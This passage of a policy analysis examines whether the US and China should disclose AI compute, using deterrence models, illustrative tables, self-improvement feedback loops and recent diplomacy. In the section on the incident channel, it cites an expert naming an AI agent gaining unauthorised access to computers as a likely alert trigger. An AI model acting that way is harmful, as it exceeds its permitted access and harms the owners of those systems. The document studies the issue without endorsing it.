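Epoch AI notes that developers may use the same data centers to run experiments, train new models and serve customers. Xinhua reported that China's computing facilities were running at 71.4% of capacity, but that figure does not show what the computing was used for.

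A state can also change how it uses its chips much faster than it can build a data center. A Chinese industry official forecast that inference (running finished models) will take up 85% of the country's AI compute. If a state with that split moved 15 percentage points of its compute from inference to training, the share available for everything other than inference would double from 15% to 30% without the state buying any chips. Its declared total would still be accurate. A rival that sees every chip purchase may therefore still be unlikely to detect the project it fears.

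A site's size is not a reliable guide either. The largest data center may not contain the largest training cluster, because its operator can divide it among many jobs. A developer could also link several sites for one training run. Epoch AI says this is uncommon today, although developers have done it on a smaller scale.

Finding out what the chips are doing would therefore take more intrusive inspections than counting them.

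### Why equal compute can produce unequal systems

Two states that declare the same total compute may have very different abilities. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because they are slow at arithmetic. But they have a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers them arguably better than the H100 for inference. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese-made chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. A single total could therefore understate how many AI systems China can run and overstate how easily it can train new ones.

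Better training methods make compute an even less reliable guide to capability. In 2025 Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had apparently gained more from training a smaller model further than from making the model larger. A rival that judged OpenAI by the compute used in its latest training run would have thought the company was losing capability.

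Researchers disagree widely about how fast methods improve. By their estimates, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year by a factor of between about 3 and about 60. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates that are higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

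This disagreement greatly affects what a rival can infer from a declaration. If the yearly factor is 60, a developer whose methods are two months ahead can match a rival that has twice as many chips. If it is 3, the developer needs a lead of nearly eight months. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of total performance and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. To make up for that gap, China's methods would have to be about five months ahead at the high estimate and about eighteen months at the low one.

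Compute totals are therefore a better guide to relative strength when the gap between two states is large. They are also a better guide when both states use much the same methods, since improvements then help both. But a state that has found a better method has good reason to keep it secret.

### Whether capability jumps

A rival would have less to fear from hidden improvements if AI became more capable at a predictable rate. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a method developed by Ho and colleagues to place many AI models and tests on one scale. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, at about 15 points a year. The best score has risen at close to that pace since.

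Scores on single tests can change much more suddenly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% at its launch in March 2026. The best score was 30% in July and 63% in early September. At its usual rate, the index would rise by only about seven points in six months.

Part of a jump may also come from the testing method. GPT-6 Astra scored the 63% with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the test. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% on the same day with software that included features designed by OpenAI.

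Steady improvement on individual steps can produce a jump in success on a whole task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 97.7% per step it succeeds 31% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. The ARC Prize Foundation does not score its test this way, but many long tasks have a similar structure.

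A sudden rise in an AI system's test score does not immediately bring a similar rise in military value, because a state still has to turn the system into something useful. But military value could also change suddenly while the index rises at its normal rate. Breaking into a well-defended computer network may also take many correct steps, so an AI system could go from almost always failing to usually succeeding during that steady rise.

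AI could also speed up the research that improves it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each loop depends on the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose that 1% better AI makes research 0.8% faster, and 1% faster research makes AI 0.5% better. The product is 0.4, so a 1% improvement leads to another 0.4%, then 0.16%, and the total levels off at about 1.7%. If the product were greater than 1, each improvement would lead to a larger one and progress would keep accelerating.

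Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for this but appear to be getting stronger. The researchers also distinguish narrow gains from broad ones, because AI systems may get better at tests of AI research without getting better at other valuable work. In that case, rapid progress inside an AI company would be weak evidence of a power shift.

A rival might not notice when the feedback loops in AI research became strong enough to make progress self-amplifying. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this can happen before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying. Whether it is self-amplifying depends on how strong the feedback is compared with how quickly further research becomes harder. If organisations share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying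 even though no single organisation is, so even a complete account of one country's AI research might not reveal the change.

### What governments now tell each other

China and the United States have no public agreement to declare their AI compute. China publishes totals in announcements about industrial growth, and no outside inspector has verified them. The Chinese government could probably declare more, since its industry ministry says it now monitors computing power nationwide (China Daily, *Nation's smart computing scale surges*, 2026). The American government may know less about how others use American compute. When ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, none would answer.

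In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which the US calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for reporting incidents. In the descriptions quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits but do not mention compute.

On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would come closer to what a rival needs to know than a chip count would, but it would cover testing methods rather than results. If both countries adopted the same tests, any results they later exchanged would be easier to interpret, though either country could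 still withhold its best model.

The US-China AI incident channel may reveal capabilities indirectly. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. The other government would also learn from such an alert that the sender's AI can break into those computers. This gives both sides a reason to say little, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how they protect sensitive information. EconoTimes reported on 17 November 2026, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

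Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise is about how each state will use AI, which neither could check by counting the other's chips. It is unclear from public reports whether the dialogue also met in November, as planned.

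Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days before the summit, and that China opposed the restriction. Remote access accounts for more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. To enforce the new rules, US officials will probably need cloud companies to identify their customers. The United States might therefore learn more about China's compute from its own export controls than from anything China has agreed to disclose.

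## Which model fits compute whose value jumps near a threshold

AI compute meets some of the conditions of nearly every model, but no model fits it fully. The growing stock of chips is mostly commercial and fairly easy to see, as in the models of visible power shifts. A decision to use those chips to try to build AGI is easier to hide, as in the model of hidden investment. Which model fits better depends largely on whether the strategic value of compute rises steadily or jumps.

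### Commerce and choice

A threat can stop a build-up only if it influences the people who decide on it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, one state decides whether to arm, but companies make many of the important decisions in AI. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that companies' timelines and incentives can differ from those of governments. To stop an American company from building a data center, China would have to frighten the American government into restraining the company. Karl Mueller writes in the same collection that the American government has only limited influence over the private AI sector, while China's AI industry is more centrally controlled. An American threat might therefore work better on China than a Chinese threat would on the United States.

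A rival may see little difference between a company and its government. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that Chinese military researchers who studied AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way may respond to commercial growth as if it were a military buildup.

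Chips that a company bought for commercial reasons can make a later military project very cheap. In the hidden-investment model, deterring a cheaper project requires a higher chance of detection. If the effect of militarization (E) is 0.4 and a state has to buy the chips at a cost of 0.1, a 75% chance of detection is enough. If the state already has access to the chips and redirecting them costs only 0.01, the chance must be 97.5%.

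Redirecting chips also gives a rival little warning. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of the collection, expect AI to let armed forces convert some civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months. The rival may have only the length of a training run to decide whether to attack and to carry out the attack.

### What a rival can see

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that rivals can probably see and sabotage advanced AI projects today, because these projects need many thousands of advanced chips. It warns that this could change. For threats of sabotage to keep AI progress slow, security at the main projects must be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing their AI systems but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects. A company that improves its security against theft could therefore weaken deterrence between states.

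Patell and Guest explain that a state trying to prove its AI is harmless would have to show both that the AI systems its rivals know about lack dangerous capabilities or are unwilling to use them, and that it has no secret systems. Ruling out secret data centers might require tracking much of the compute in the country.

Suppose a state has 2 million chips and needs 200,000 of them for a training run that would cross the capability threshold. Inspectors must account for more than 90% of the chips to rule out a secret run. A year later, better training methods have cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds, and the state's stock has grown to 2.5 times its earlier size. The run now needs about 67,000 of 5 million chips, so inspectors must account for almost 99%. These rates are close to the lower estimates of progress in training methods and to the measured growth of AI supercomputers.

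Kreps is more hopeful about monitoring. She suggests that states could verify AI development by tracking compute, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, without intrusive inspections. These methods could reveal a large undeclared data center, but they would be less useful for finding out how a declared one is being used.

### What an attack would undo

In the basic hidden-investment model, an attack destroys the whole investment. Bombing a data center would destroy its chips, but the developers would still know how to train the system, and if training had finished, they might have stored copies elsewhere. An attack is therefore much more likely to work before training ends than after.

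*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a rival could easily observe and attack an American government project in a single desert compound. The existing American industry is much more spread out, and Mueller thinks a few low-casualty strikes with bombs or missiles would not be enough to cripple it. An attacker could also target chip factories, power supplies or researchers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better hardware and algorithms will probably make any deterrence regime temporary. If a dangerous project comes to need only a small data center, a rival will find it harder to detect and to destroy. They add that a conflict could eventually escalate if the states do not reduce the threats they pose to each other while deterrence lasts.

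### Whether both sides are exposed

Large data centers are fixed targets, so two leading AI powers could each destroy many of the other's. This vulnerability alone does not create much fear of surprise attack, because a state can still launch missiles after losing its data centers.

In the earlier first-strike game, a state lost 10 if it waited while its rival struck, and it struck first if it thought the chance of an attack was above 33%. If a surprise attack destroys only data centers and the state can still retaliate in full, it might lose 6.5 instead of 10. It would then strike first only if it thought the chance of an attack was above 80%.

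The fear would be greater if armed forces depended on the data centers. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could encourage states, especially weaker ones that are losing ground, to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. If a strike on a data center could delay or prevent retaliation, the limit would fall back towards 33%. Separating training clusters from military AI, as Katzke and Futerman propose, would reduce this danger.

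Exposure on both sides may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gladly trades a rook for the opponent's queen. The state might accept the loss of its own data centers if it could destroy more valuable ones.

### A jump in the hidden-investment model

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes one way the value of compute could jump. Developers could run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made AI progress only ten times as fast overall, a decade of progress would take one year. Suppose a country is six months ahead when this begins, and its rival continues at the old pace. Six months later, the rival would need five years at that pace to reach the leader's position, even if the leader has bought no more chips.

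Military power might rise more slowly. Fearon expects armed forces to need time to build, test and learn to operate new equipment, and Mueller assumes that integrating AGI widely into armed forces and economies would take more than a few years. The delay could be much shorter for attacks that need little new equipment, such as cyberattacks.

The following table applies Debs and Monteiro's formulas to illustrative numbers, which are not estimates for real AI projects. In every row, the project costs the target 0.1.

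| Case | Effect of militarization (E) | Cost of attack (C) | Chance of detection | Chance of attack | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 0.4 | 0.2 | 80% | 0% | No attacks |
| After the jump | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 69% | 20% |
| After the jump, with severe retaliation | 0.8 | 1 | 80% | 0% | No attacks |
| Open attack, poor detection | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% | 67% | 25% |
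| Covert sabotage, poor detection | 0.4 | 0.05 | 50% | 56% | 70% |

Before the jump, the target does not invest because the 80% chance of detection is above the 75% needed to deter it. If E doubles to 0.8, the chance needed rises to 87.5%. The target now invests about 63% of the time, and the deterrer detects and attacks 80% of these projects. It also attacks after about 38% of ambiguous signals. The overall chance of attack rises from zero to about 69%, although the target discloses as much as before.

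The danger comes from value rising faster than cost. If the cost of the project had also doubled, to 0.2, the required chance of detection would still be 75% and there would be no attack. Smooth growth may work more like this, with each improvement requiring more spending on compute. But near a threshold, a small extra investment could be worth a great deal.

A jump also makes unreliable attacks more dangerous. Suppose the deterrer is certain to detect a project. When E is 0.4, the deterrer is willing to attack if the attack has more than a 50% chance of working, but the target is deterred only if that chance is at least 75%. Between 50% and 75%, the target builds openly and the deterrer attacks. When E is 0.8, this range widens to 25% to 87.5%. As before, the model overstates the problem because it ignores the target's other losses from an attack.

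This is a problem for Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Suppose greater resilience cuts an attack's chance of success after the jump from 90% to 60%. The rival can no longer deter the project by threatening to attack, but it still has a reason to attack. To remove that reason, resilience would have to cut the chance below 25%, unless it also reduced the harm the rival expected from the project.

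### Retaliation and covert sabotage

Nuclear weapons could make an open attack more harmful to the deterrer than the shift in power it would prevent. If the risk of retaliation raises C to 1 while E is 0.8, the deterrer does not attack even if it can see the whole project. The target keeps building, because 0.8 is far more than the 0.1 it spends. Fearon's argument that AGI will not defeat nuclear weapons supports this case, since it implies that two nuclear powers could still retaliate after the jump. Disclosure would then have little effect on the decision to attack or on the race.

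Nuclear threats do less to deter small or untraceable attacks, so a rival that cannot safely bomb a data center may turn to covert sabotage.

In the last row of the table, sabotage costs the deterrer only 0.05, so it is willing to act when it sees a 12.5% chance that the other state has a dangerous project. For an open attack, which costs 0.2, the threshold is 50%. In 100 disputes, the deterrer would carry out about 56 acts of sabotage, about 39 of them against states with no dangerous project. If it used open attacks instead, it would launch about 67, about 17 of them against such states.

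Sabotage may also be less effective, because, as Mueller points out, attacks small enough to hide may do only limited damage. If sabotage worked half the time, even certain detection would not deter a project with an E of 0.4, so the target would keep building and the deterrer would keep sabotaging. The victim of mistaken sabotage might also retaliate if it found out who was responsible, so the real cost could be much higher than 0.05.

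### Smooth growth, a known jump and an unknown one

The model of visible power shifts can show how the timing of a jump changes the effect of disclosure. Suppose again, using illustrative numbers, that a rising state's chance of winning a war will increase from 30% to 80%. Attacking before the rise is worth 6 out of a possible 10 to the declining state.

| Path of the rising state | What the declining state does | Value to the declining state |
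|---|---|---|
| Ten equal yearly steps | Keeps the peace | 7.3 |
| One jump, due in exactly ten years | Attacks after nine years | 7.2 |
| One jump, with a 10% chance each year | Keeps the peace | 6.7 |
| One jump, with a 20% chance each year | Attacks at once | 6 |

When growth is smooth, the two states can adjust their bargain every year, so exact figures for the stock of compute matter little unless the rival has misjudged the trend.

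When both sides know the date of the jump, the declining state bargains for nine years and attacks in the last year before it. Disclosing when a new data center will open, or when a decisive training run will finish, could give the declining state the date it needs to time this attack. Without the disclosure, the third row of the table might apply instead, where the average wait is also ten years but there is no preventive attack. The rising state would then get 3.3 instead of 2, so it has a good reason to keep the date secret.

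A state that already has AGI knows roughly where the threshold is, so it may be better able to predict when its rival will reach it. Burdette and Demelash describe a motive to protect a monopoly, and this ability would strengthen that motive.

A promise of restraint is also hardest to believe when the jump is certain. Patell and Guest show why a state cannot prove good intentions just by spending money. Suppose a peaceful state would gain 2 from avoiding an attack, while an aggressive state would gain 5 because it could later dominate its rival. The aggressive state would pay any amount the peaceful state would, so paying would not show that a state is peaceful. They suggest that a state might instead place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. But the assets would have to be worth more to the state than domination, which could require an enormous sum.

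If neither side knows when the jump will come, the declining state waits when it thinks the chance of a jump is below about 15% a year and attacks at once when it thinks the chance is higher. Uncertainty can therefore prevent an attack, as in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, or bring it forward. For example, at 20% a year the jump is five years away on average, and the state attacks at once. If it knew the jump was exactly five years away, it would bargain for four years before attacking.

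A count of chips is of little help here because it does not show how much compute is needed to cross the threshold. If a declaration raised the rival's estimate from 10% to 12% a year, the rival would still wait, but an equally small rise from 14% to 16% could lead it to stop waiting.

The rival may also doubt that there will be a jump at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which the players are unsure whether superintelligence is possible and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. A confident frontrunner may have more reason to race without technological uncertainty, but neither player can always be certain of winning when that uncertainty exists.

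Patell and Guest think a promise of restraint is more useful when a rival doubts that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other countries. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 60%, 70% and 50%, each assuming the ones before it. It then sees a 21% risk of destruction. If it would attack at any risk above 15%, American measures that cut the last estimate to 30% would keep the peace by lowering the total risk to about 13%. But if a compute declaration also led the rival to put the chance of the United States getting the advantage at 90%, the total would rise to about 16%, and the rival would attack.

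### Disclosing quantity, use and location

The models of visible power shifts and hidden investment fit AI compute best. Visible power shifts describe commercial growth in the number of chips, which is hard to stop with threats, so disclosing it mainly changes what a rival expects. Hidden investment describes a decision to use the chips for a bid for AGI, which is easier to deter in principle, but which a rival is much less likely to see. The models of misjudged strength fit less well because a count of chips is a poor measure of capability, and the first-strike model fits well only if armed forces depend on the data centers.

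The final table gives the most likely effect of each kind of disclosure in each model, followed by a condition that would change it.

| Model | Quantity of compute | Use of compute | Location of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged strength | Calming, unless differences in methods make the count misleading | Calming, unless it exposes an advantage that the rival can then neutralise | Neutral, unless it helps the rival win a war |
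| Visible power shift | Neutral, unless the rival has misjudged the rate of growth | Dangerous if it dates a jump, unless it also lets the rival verify a limit | Dangerous, unless there are too many sites to destroy |
| Hidden investment | Neutral, unless it makes secret projects much easier to detect | Calming before a project starts, but dangerous once it is under way | Dangerous, unless it makes the threat of attack reliable enough to deter the project |
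| Watching a programme | Neutral, unless it shows that the project is still too small to succeed | Dangerous late in a project, but calming if it proves the project is at an early stage | Dangerous, unless inspectors need it to verify a deal |
| Fear of surprise attack | Neutral, unless the chips control weapons | Calming if it shows that no attack is coming, unless it also reveals a temporary weakness | Dangerous if armed forces depend on the sites, but otherwise nearly neutral |
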